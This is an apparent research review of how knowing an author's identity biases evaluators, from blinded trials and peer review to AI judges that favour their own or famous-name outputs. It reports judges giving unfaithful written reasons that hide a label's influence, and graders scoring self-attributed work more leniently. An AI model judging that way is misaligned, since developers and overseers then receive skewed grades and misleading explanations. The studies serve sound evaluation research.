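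Subjectivity is the most intuitive explanation, since whether a patient has died leaves little room for opinion, but the evidence for it is weaker than one might expect. In Hróbjartsson's trials, the ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, but the association was not significant in a formal test. MetaBLIND's estimates showed a slight trend in the opposite direction, from 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes to 1.10 for the most, again with wide intervals.

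The comparisons within trials are better evidence that knowing the treatment can change a verdict, because both assessors saw the same patients. But few trials use two sets of assessors, so these comparisons are weaker evidence about the typical trial. A later synthesis, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, concludes that unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits on yes-or-no outcomes, with moderate certainty from comparisons within trials and low certainty from comparisons between trials. Moustgaard and colleagues did not expect their result, and they still recommend blinding wherever feasible.

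### Names on manuscripts

Peer review is a closer parallel to AI judging, because the evaluator reads a text and blinding usually hides the author's identity. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, ran an experiment at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. They randomly divided the reviewers into two groups and showed authors' names and affiliations to only one. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group.

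They then predicted whether a reviewer who saw the names would recommend acceptance, using the blind reviewers' scores as the measure of quality. For papers of equal measured quality, a famous author multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63, a top university by 1.58 and a top company by 2.10. These multipliers would raise a 25% chance of a positive recommendation to about 35% for a famous author or a top university and 41% for a top company. Papers with a female author had a multiplier of 0.78, which was not statistically significant in this experiment but was consistent with the significant disadvantage that Tomkins and colleagues found when they pooled studies.

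The names changed which papers reviewers favoured, but the average score was nearly the same in both groups, −2.07 with names and −1.90 without. An organiser who monitored only the average would have missed the effect.

These effects may be overstated for two reasons. First, reviewers bid for the papers they wanted, and those who saw names bid for fewer (19.9 on average against 24.9) and favoured top institutions. Some of the enthusiasm for well-known authors may therefore come from reviewers who already liked their work. Second, the statistical test uses blind scores to measure quality, and *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) examines how the test behaves when those scores are noisy. If famous authors do write better papers and two blind reviews measure quality imprecisely, fame carries some additional information about quality, which can appear as bias in the test. The blind scores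 were noisy, with a correlation of only 0.38 between two reviewers of the same paper. The conference nevertheless adopted double-blind review from 2018.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided both problems by using a single paper and controlling what reviewers knew when they agreed to read it. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42, wrote the paper together at the same university. A finance journal invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript showed Smith's name alone, Inoua's name alone or no name. The journal received 313 reports in these three conditions.

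| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.4% | 24.8% | 9.9% |
| None | 48.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.6% | 18.6% | 58.8% |

The experiment used only one paper and had no independent measure of its quality, so it can't show which group judged the paper most accurately. But reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher ratings to the paper's organisation and to its figures and tables, which they could inspect for themselves. A laureate's name may be good evidence about a paper that is hard to assess, but it should add very little on these points. The higher ratings therefore look more like a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing raises the ratings of everything else.

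### When reviewers guess, and when anonymity backfires

*Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (Le Goues, Brun and colleagues, 2018) tested how often anonymity fails by asking reviewers at three software conferences to guess who had written the papers. Depending on the conference, 70% to 86% of reviews came with no guess, and 74% to 90% came without a correct one. These figures suggest that reviewers who guessed usually named at least one author correctly. Reviewers who considered themselves experts on the topic guessed more often but were no more likely to be right.

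Even perfect anonymity can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Tomkins and colleagues summarise a 1991 study by the economist Rebecca Blank that randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. Hiding names made no significant difference to acceptance for authors at the highest- or lowest-ranked institutions. Authors at middle-ranked institutions did better when reviewers knew who they were, as did foreign authors and those outside universities.

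Blinding can harm the people it is meant to protect, as happened in a hiring experiment in France. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated a programme in which the French public employment service randomly sent volunteer firms either ordinary CVs or CVs without names. Firms that received anonymous CVs were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates than firms that received ordinary ones. The firms that volunteered may already have been well disposed towards these candidates. Employers who could see that an applicant belonged to a minority may also have made allowances for weak points in the CV, which anonymity prevented.

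Something similar happened in the Nobel experiment. When the invitation named Inoua, the researchers who agreed to review his paper judged it less harshly than those who had accepted an anonymous invitation. His disadvantage relative to fully anonymous review was no longer statistically significant. Blinding removes both favourable and unfavourable treatment, so its effect on a group depends on which was stronger beforehand.

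### First scores and first speakers

Reviewers can also be influenced by their own earlier verdicts. Many conferences let authors reply to reviews, but reviewers seldom change their scores afterwards. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 108 researchers that tested whether anchoring on the first score was the reason. One group scored a flawed version of a paper, then revised its scores after seeing a correction. The control group saw only the corrected version.

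The flaw lowered initial scores, as intended. A randomly chosen member of the control group had a 64% chance of giving the paper's evaluation a higher initial score than a member of the group that saw the flaw, counting ties as half. After the correction this figure was 49%, where 50% means no difference, so the group that saw the flaw had fully caught up. The overall scores showed the same pattern, starting from a smaller difference (59%). This is good evidence against strong anchoring in these conditions, although a trial of this size could miss a weak effect.

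*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020) tested whether reviewers follow the first person to speak. At ICML, a large machine-learning conference, the organisers randomly chose whether to ask a supporter or a critic of a paper to open the discussion. They found no evidence that the first speaker's opinion affected the decision. All the reviewers had recorded their own scores before reading anyone else's, which may have protected them from this influence. But the reviewers who joined the discussions had given lower initial scores than reviewers as a whole, so a discussion could still lean towards rejection even if nobody followed the first speaker.

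At WSDM, the organisers revealed authors' names to everyone before the discussion. Reviewers then changed only 73 of about 1,950 scores, and those who had been blind did not change theirs significantly more often than the others. A verdict recorded blind therefore seems to change little after unmasking, at least among people.

### What carries over to AI judges

In the strongest human experiments, two evaluators judge the same work with different information about it. Two people are usually needed because a neurologist who has examined a patient blind cannot forget that examination before doing another. Some of the difference between their verdicts therefore comes from differences between the evaluators themselves. A developer can avoid this by giving one model the same answer twice, masked and unmasked, in separate contexts, so that the second run has no memory of the first.

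Having the same model score each item with and without the author's name makes a bias much easier to measure. Suppose scores have a variance of 1. With the correlation of 0.38 between WSDM's blind reviewers, the difference between two people's scores for one paper has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.38), or 1.24. If a model's scores in two separate runs have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the difference is 2 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.2. The developer then needs about a sixth as many items to estimate the average effect of a name with the same precision. Models can also give different scores to identical prompts, so the developer needs to run some masked items twice to measure how much of the difference is due to chance. Because the developer assigns the items, a judge cannot choose favourite authors as the WSDM reviewers could.

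The size of observer bias in clinical trials can't be used to estimate the bias of a particular judge model, because it depends on what assessors hope for and varies widely even between trials. The reassuring results on anchoring and herding may not apply to judge models either, because they come from researchers who had formed their own opinion of the paper, whereas a judge model may receive an earlier score together with the work.

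AI judges may also be harder to blind than human ones. Tomkins and colleagues describe an experiment in which Peters and Ceci took twelve published papers by prestigious authors and resubmitted them under invented names to the journals that had printed them. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed. A language model that encountered those papers in training might recognise many more. Tomkins and colleagues also cite work in which a program identified who wrote anonymous papers with 40% to 50% accuracy, rising to 80% for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. Medical researchers have indices for estimating how well blinding held, and AI evaluators need them at least as much.

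A conference also divides its decisions among hundreds of reviewers, whose individual preferences partly cancel out. When a developer uses one model to grade 10,000 answers, that model's preferences affect every grade. Grading more answers makes the resulting ranking more precise but doesn't reduce its bias.

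## Telling a judge who wrote the answer

Researchers have run similar experiments on AI judges by showing them identical work under different authorship labels (statements of who wrote it). A label can affect a judge for several reasons. If a Claude model scores an answer higher when the prompt adds "written by Claude", it may be favouring itself, or it may associate the name with good work. In the second case, a judge from another company might raise the score too. A judge biased against AI writing in general would lower the score instead.

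These effects distort different comparisons. A judge's favouritism towards itself matters when the judge is also a competitor. Deference to a famous name can distort any ranking where the judge sees names. Distrust of AI affects comparisons between AI and human work, but largely cancels out when every competitor is an AI.

### "Your own selection" or "another language model"

The experiments by Chae and colleagues, in which judges rated sets of story constraints, come closest to isolating a model's favouritism towards itself. The researchers asked each of ten models to pick the 20 constraints most useful for writing a single story from a pool of 200, each one sentence long. Each model did this 30 times, producing 300 sets. Because all the sentences came from the same pool, a judge could not recognise or prefer a particular model's writing style.

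The sets still contained clues to their source. For each set, a simple classifier found the five most similar sets and chose the model that had made the most of them. It identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

In the first experiment, the judges rated all 300 sets without labels. Seven of the ten gave their own sets a higher average score than other models' sets, and the gap was largest for Kimi K2.6 (1.09 points on the seven-point scale) and GPT-5.5 (0.86). Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B rated their own sets lower, by 0.67 and 0.90. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's sets highly, so Kimi's high scores for its own sets were not necessarily favouritism.

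Chae and colleagues therefore estimated self-preference after allowing for each judge's severity and the general quality of each model's sets. When they excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, self-preference was 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06). With all ten judges it was 0.18, but the interval ran from −0.08 to 0.44 once they allowed self-preference to differ between judges. Some judges may still favour themselves while others do the opposite, but the group showed no clear self-preference, even though a classifier could identify the source of a set half the time. This result may not extend to ordinary prose, which gives a judge many more clues about its source.

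The second experiment added the labels. For each judge, the researchers matched 40 of its own sets with 40 sets from other models that it had scored almost equally when blind. The judge then rated every set under both labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points, whether or not it was true. The true source made a difference of only 0.02 points, which mainly confirms that the matching worked.

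Comparing these scores with the blind ones shows whether a judge raised the scores of "own" work or lowered those of "other" work:

| Judge | Change when labelled "own" | Change when labelled "other" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
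| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label. On average, the "own" label raised scores by 0.15 points and the "other" label lowered them by 0.28, so about two-thirds of the gap came from judges marking down work attributed to another model. Truthfully telling a judge that another model wrote an answer may therefore lead to a lower score than naming no author.

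The reason judges mark this work down is less clear. The phrase "another language model" implies both that the judge didn't write the work and that a machine did, and either could lower the score. Some of the change could also come from adding any opening sentence at all, because the blind prompt had none. That might explain why Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels.

Chae and colleagues repeated the labelling experiment with 90 research proposals that a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale. As a share of the scale, this is about a third of the earlier effect. The label raised novelty scores by 0.24 and excitement scores by 0.21, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Perhaps judges rate ideas as less feasible when they rate them as more novel, although the experiment didn't test this.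 A developer who averaged novelty and feasibility would see little of the label's effect on either.

### Model names as reputations

Naming the model that wrote an answer lets its reputation influence the judge. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a short blog post for each of ten titles. The same three models then voted for the best post under each title, with no names shown, with the true names, and with two arrangements of false names. The table shows how often each judge voted for its own posts.

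| Judge | No names | True names | Own posts under a false name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 44.7% | 25.8% as "Gemini" |
| Gemini | 45.3% | 11.3% | 51.4% as "Claude" |
| Claude | 46.7% | 60.0% | 54.2% as "ChatGPT"; 18.5% as "Gemini" |

When the judges saw the true names, only Claude voted for its own posts more often, and the other two judges also gave most of their votes to Claude's posts. Simple self-preference doesn't explain this, because it would have led all three to vote for their own posts more often. Gemini mostly stopped voting for its own posts when they carried its name, and voted for them again when they carried Claude's. The judges seem to have taken the name "Claude" as a sign of a good post and "Gemini" as a sign of a bad one.

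ChatGPT and Claude may have had some reason to disfavor posts labeled as Gemini's, since they had given Gemini's posts only 7% to 12% of their votes even without names. But when the names were false, they applied that opinion to the wrong posts. Scores for specific qualities changed less than votes did, by at most 12 percentage points, and scores for conciseness barely changed.

The study used only ten titles and no significance tests. It changed all the names at once, so a post could lose votes because a rival had been given a better-regarded name. The ranking of names may not hold for newer judges, because models' reputations change with new releases and newer training data reflects those changes.

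*Section 4b*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a test of whether Claude models grade transcripts more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 favoured the labelled transcripts by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 showed clearer favouritism, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in between. The test is useful evidence about graders that Anthropic might use on its own models, but it can't separate self-preference from the effect of reputation, because "Claude" is both the grader's own name and a well-known product. Giving the same transcripts and labels to a Gemini or GPT grader would help to separate the two.

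Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested whether newer judges would choose the worse answer if it carried a famous name. They used 439 pairs of answers from CALM, a benchmark of biases in AI judges. They labeled the worse answer in each pair with the name of a strong model, such as GPT-5.6, and the better answer with the name of an old, weak one, such as Llama-2-7B. They counted a judge as biased only if the names changed clearly more than 5% of its verdicts, on top of the share that changed when it saw the original prompt twice.

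None of the five language models from 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B) met this threshold, but three of eight typed decision models did. Typed decision models return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, and developers have begun to use them as cheap judges. In this study, a typical 2026 language model cost 37 times as much per judgment.

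The 2026 judges had improved on some other cues but not on all of them:

- **Order.** Swapping the two answers changed at most 6% of the 2026 judges' verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37% and 21% for two judges from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.
- **Length.** GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. The 2026 judges penalised it, and all five were biased against the better answer when it was the padded one.
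- **Tone and citations.** Emotional wording and invented citations influenced the 2026 judges as much as the 2024 ones.

The result for names is compatible with the label effect that Chae and colleagues found, even though most of their judges also date from 2026. Lukassen and colleagues told the judges in every condition to ignore the assistants' names. They also asked which of two answers was better. A label that adds a few tenths of a point to a score won't change that verdict if the other answer is clearly better, but it will change an average score or a training reward.

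### People, experts and machines

Other experiments tell the judge what kind of author wrote a text without naming a model. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between two texts, using 100 pairs of explanatory answers and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people. They gave the two texts in each pair different author labels, then swapped the labels and measured how much more often the judge chose the first text under one label than under the other. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

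| Judge and texts | "Human" over "LLM" | "Human" over "unknown source" | "LLM" over "unknown source" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini, answers | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, stories | 16 | 14 | 4 |
| Gemini, stories | 22 | 6 | 5 |

Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges rank humans above LLMs and LLMs above unknown sources. The evidence that judges prefer "human" to "LLM" is convincing for stories. The position of "unknown" is much less certain, because with 100 pairs a net change of four or five verdicts could be chance. If LLMs ranked in the middle, "human" should also have a smaller advantage over "LLM" than over "unknown", but its advantage over "LLM" is larger in three of the four rows.

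The label "human expert" had a stronger effect, giving an 18-point advantage over "unknown". The researchers tested it only with GPT-4o on explanatory answers, and never directly against "human". In the same setting, dating one text to 2025 and the other to 1950 gave the newer-dated text a 30-point advantage, more than any authorship label did.

None of the judges mentioned a label in their written reasons. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, even when swapping the labels had changed the verdict. Reading a judge's explanation is therefore a poor way to check whether an author's identity influenced the verdict.

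Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, varied both the label and the true author. They took 150 health questions, each with one answer by a human professional and one by GPT-4o, and labelled the answers "human authored" or "AI-generated". Forty people without medical backgrounds rated their trust in a selection of the answers on a five-point scale. Their ratings averaged 3.80 under the human label and 3.67 under the AI label. But the answers GPT-4o had actually written averaged 3.85, while the professionals' answers averaged 3.62. Eight AI judges also tended to trust answers more when they were labelled human or written by GPT-4o, although the label effect was not statistically significant for every judge.

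These tendencies partly cancel out when the labels are true. People rated GPT-4o's answers 0.25 points above the professionals' when both carried the human label, and 0.22 points above when both carried the AI label. With true labels, the gap was 0.11, so honest labelling would halve GPT-4o's apparent advantage in a comparison like this. The smaller gap isn't necessarily more accurate, because trust ratings from people without medical training can't establish which answers were medically better.

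Sun and colleagues also examined the internal workings of six open models. When scoring, the models gave the label more attention (a measure of how strongly a model draws on each part of its input) than the answer, relative to length. But a meaningless placeholder in the same position received even more, so high attention doesn't show that a label increased trust. The models were less certain of their scores with the AI label than with the human label or the placeholder, which left them about equally certain. This suggests that the AI label's meaning mattered, not just its presence.

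In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found a task on which labels influenced people much more than they influenced AI judges. They asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy such as a hasty generalisation. Comments with a fallacy averaged 3.35 out of 5 when labelled as written by a human, 2.53 when labelled as written by AI, and 2.40 with no label. People apparently became more lenient when they believed the author was human, rather than harsher when they believed it was AI. Sun and colleagues showed people only labelled answers, so they couldn't distinguish extra trust in humans from distrust of AI.

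GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments, and no two labels produced significantly different scores. Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the difference in results may come from the question the judges answered. A judge can see a fallacy in the text, whereas the reliability of health advice depends partly on facts outside it. An author's identity adds less information when the judge can check the work directly, as Schurz's hiring example illustrates. The two studies differ in other ways too, so confirming this would take a single experiment in which judges answer both questions about the same texts.

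### When the author doesn't fit the argument

A judge may also react to a mismatch between a claim and its stated author. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral rate their agreement with 4,800 statements that these models had written on political, social and health topics. Each model rated every statement under ten conditions, for 192,000 ratings in total. One condition named no author, and the others attributed the statement to a person, a person from a particular country, an unspecified LLM or one of the four models.

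Attributing a statement to an LLM made little difference. Compared with no attribution, it lowered agreement by 0.85 percentage points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek and 0.34 for Grok, and raised it by 0.60 for o3-mini. Telling a model that it had written the statement lowered agreement in three of the four models, the opposite of self-favouritism. But the models already agreed with most statements at well over 90%, which left little room for a label to raise their ratings.

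The phrase "a person from China" had a much larger effect. It lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6 points overall and by 24 points on international relations, where Grok's agreement fell by 14. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty fell from 85% to 0% when the author changed from "a person" to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author became "a person from the USA", because the proposal didn't match the American system.

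In these examples, the models' judgments seem to have depended on whether the statement was typical of its supposed author. General distrust of Chinese or American authors would not explain why the effect varied so much by topic. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese person than with unattributed ones. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) also finds that a source's effect depends on the argument, for instance when it attributes a national-security argument to the activist group CODEPINK. A fixed bonus or penalty for each source can't explain the ratings it reports. Its experiments didn't vary a source's credibility and expected position separately, so a mismatch between source and argument is a plausible explanation but not an established one.

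Subtracting a label's average effect would therefore leave the Taiwan statement's score far too low and make the scores of other statements attributed to the same author too high. Removing the label avoids both errors.

### Which comparison measures which effect

The experiments support different conclusions because they compare different labels:

| Study | Labels compared | What the comparison can show | What it can't show |
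|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | "Your own" and "another language model" | Whether judges favour work presented as their own | Whether they mark down other work because it is a rival's or because it is AI-made |
| Saraf and colleagues | Three model names, true and false | Whether a name helps or hurts with judges from several companies | How much of Claude's preference for "Claude" is self-preference |
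| Anthropic | Written by Claude, or no author given | How lenient Claude graders are towards work labelled as Claude's | Whether the cause is self-preference or reputation |
| Lukassen and colleagues | A strong and a weak model's name | Whether famous names reverse verdicts | Small changes in scores; self-preference |
| Marioriyad and colleagues | Human, expert, LLM, unknown | Whether judges prefer one kind of author | Self-preference; the effect of a particular model's name |
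| Sun and colleagues; Nahar and colleagues | Human and AI, with mixed authorship in the second study | Whether judges treat human and AI authors differently | Whether "AI" makes a judge think of itself or of other models |
| Germani and Spitale | People, nationalities, LLMs, model names | Whether an author's identity changes agreement with a claim | Whether it would change a rating of quality |

One experiment could measure all three effects by giving judges from several companies the same answers under four labels: "you wrote this", "another AI system wrote this", "a person wrote this" and a specific model's name. The difference in scores between the first two labels would measure self-preference. The difference between "a person" and "another AI system" would measure how the judge treats AI authors in general. The difference between the named model and "another AI system", using only judges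 from other companies, would measure the effect of the name's reputation. Replacing the label with a neutral sentence would show how much any extra sentence changes the score.

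## Self-preference when the author's name is hidden

Removing the author's name doesn't necessarily blind a judge, because the text may still reveal the author. Chae and colleagues found no clear self-preference in their unlabelled experiment, but their judges rated sets of sentences from a shared pool. When a judge rates its own ordinary writing, it also sees its own wording and its own opinion of the right answer, and a fresh context removes neither.

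### Recognition and familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models favour their own unsigned text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, with no names shown. It chose the better summary in one prompt and the one it had written in a separate prompt. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could reliably distinguish its summaries only from those written by people.

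The models also favoured their own summaries by more than the difference in quality seemed to justify. Human annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's in 57% of comparisons and to Llama 2's in 63%, while GPT-4 preferred its own by much wider margins.

To test whether recognition causes this preference, the researchers further trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to tell their own summaries from others. Training on 500 articles raised both models' accuracy above 90%. Across the trained models, self-preference rose roughly in line with self-recognition.

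That result is suggestive, but a general increase in confidence could have changed both scores. Panickssery and colleagues measured recognition and preference by how confidently a model chose between two summaries, and the training made models more confident in such choices generally. Models they trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship between the two scores. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove causation.

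Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a text of *N* tokens (words or parts of words), it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | earlier tokens)),

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each token in turn. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because it wrote the text by choosing tokens it considered likely. It could therefore favour its own writing without recognising it.

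Wataoka and colleagues used conversations and human votes from Chatbot Arena. They could calculate perplexity for six of their eight judges, but not for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference in the study. Four of the six favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than human voters did. For the same four, a given difference in perplexity had about the same effect whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. This supports the familiarity account for those models, which were small and are now old.

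### Separating quality from bias

The GPT-4 result also shows how hard self-preference is to measure. GPT-4 agreed with human voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. Wataoka and colleagues took the difference, 0.52, as the size of the bias. But voters had preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons. A competent outside judge might show a similar gap, because it would usually side with GPT-4 too, and some of the other 278 votes were probably close calls.

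Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used outside judges to correct for differences in answer quality. In their model, a judge prefers its own answer with probability σ(δ + *b*), where δ is the true difference in quality, *b* is the judge's bias, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would prefer that answer with probability σ(δ), which they estimated from the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 (the "gold judgment"). Their bias score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate those answers get under the gold judgment.

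In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. The gold win rate was 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated itself by that standard, although comparing its judgments only with Llama's would suggest self-preference. On 100 questions, the gold judgments agreed with human annotators 74% of the time, and their overall win rate differed from the human one by three points, so bias scores of two or three points are hard to interpret.

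*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) makes a similar correction for medical answers by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank other judges give it. If those judges also have answers in the ranking and place their own too high, they push the model's answer down, which makes the model look more biased than it is.

Even with perfect gold judgments, a weak model that judges at random can get a high bias score. Suppose a small model's answers deserve to win 8% of comparisons, but it picks winners at random. Its answers then win 50% of the time, so its bias score is 42 points, although it has no preference for itself. This may be what happened with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest judge that Chen, Wang and colleagues tested, which scored 41.7 points. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1.

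Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where they could check which answers were correct. They considered only pairs with one correct answer and one incorrect answer, and defined two measures:

- **Legitimate self-preference:** among the verdicts in which the judge chose its own answer, the share in which that answer was correct.
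- **Harmful self-preference:** among the cases in which the judge's answer was wrong and the other was right, the share in which the judge still chose its own.

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 96.6% of the largest Qwen2.5 model's self-preference was legitimate, meaning that the answer it preferred was correct. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Stronger judges generally had a higher share of legitimate self-preference but were also more likely to choose their own answer when it was the wrong one.

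These results are compatible. Suppose a judge and a rival disagree on 100 questions, and the judge is right on 95 of them. If the judge always votes for itself without reading either answer, 95% of its self-preference is legitimate, but its harmful self-preference is 100% because it also votes for itself on all five questions it got wrong. A high legitimate share may therefore reflect a model's skill at solving problems more than its skill at judging them.

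### When the judge cannot solve the question

Harmful self-preference still mixes bias with incompetence, because it is measured only on questions the judge answered wrongly, where the judge may be guessing or repeating its mistake. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) introduced a control called the evaluator quality baseline. It replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and the judge compares that with the same correct answer. The estimate of self-preference is how much more the judge favors its own wrong answer than the other model's.

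The following invented example has five questions. Each percentage is the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer.

| Question | Judge's own wrong answer | Another model's wrong answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | +10 |
| 2 | 70% | 65% | +5 |
| 3 | 55% | 50% | +5 |
| 4 | 40% | 45% | −5 |
| 5 | 60% | 50% | +10 |
| Average | 63% | 58% | +5 |

Without the control, the judge's harmful self-preference is 63%. But the judge also gives 58% to wrong answers it didn't write, so the excess averages only 5 points across the five questions. The standard error of that average is 2.7 points, which gives a *t* statistic of 1.83, below the 2.13 needed for significance at the 5% level in a one-sided test. Twenty questions with the same average and spread would give a *t* statistic of about 3.7, which is comfortably significant.

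Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to 37,448 evaluation pairs from reproductions of four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and both Chen teams. In their main table, 28 of 54 judge-dataset combinations show a statistically significant excess, close to the 51% reported in the abstract.

In the body of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 89.6% is the share of measured self-preference that the baseline accounts for. The lay summary instead describes it as the share of reported instances without true self-preference. The figure matches the average relative reduction in the table when the four results on news summaries are left out. In the example above, the drop from 63 to 5 points would be a relative reduction of 92%.

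A large reduction partly reflects the starting point, since a judge that guesses at random starts at 50%. Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 49.8% and other models' inferior answers 50.0%, so its apparent self-preference was consistent with guessing. Larger judges still substantially favored their own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0%, 19.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For Llama-3.3-70B, the difference was 23.3 points.

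The control also has weaknesses. In one dataset, GPT-4 gave its own inferior news summaries 47.2% and the replacement summaries 70.0%. The replacements may have been better, rather than GPT-4 being strongly biased against itself, because they came from newer models and the matching required only that both summaries be worse than a third one. A replacement can also contain the same mistake as the judge's answer, and the judge may then favour both because it treats the mistake as correct. The baseline subtracts that favouritism, even though it would still make a competitor with the correct answer lose.

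Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned step by step before the verdict. With the control, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent improvement. On MATH500, reasoning raised the excess for Qwen2.5-14B from −2.8 points to 18.4.

### Yes-or-no criteria and answers of equal quality

A more specific rubric might leave less room for bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges that give a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, such as whether an answer contains no commas. Twelve models both wrote the answers and judged them. A program could check every criterion in IFEval, a test of following instructions, and in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The criteria in HealthBench, which covers medical conversations, need more judgment, so the researchers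 used the majority verdict of five models as the reference.

They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed failures by models from other families. A model family is a group of related models, usually from one developer. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table gives the ratios for six judges, with 95% intervals.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
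|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 1.10 (1.08–1.12) |

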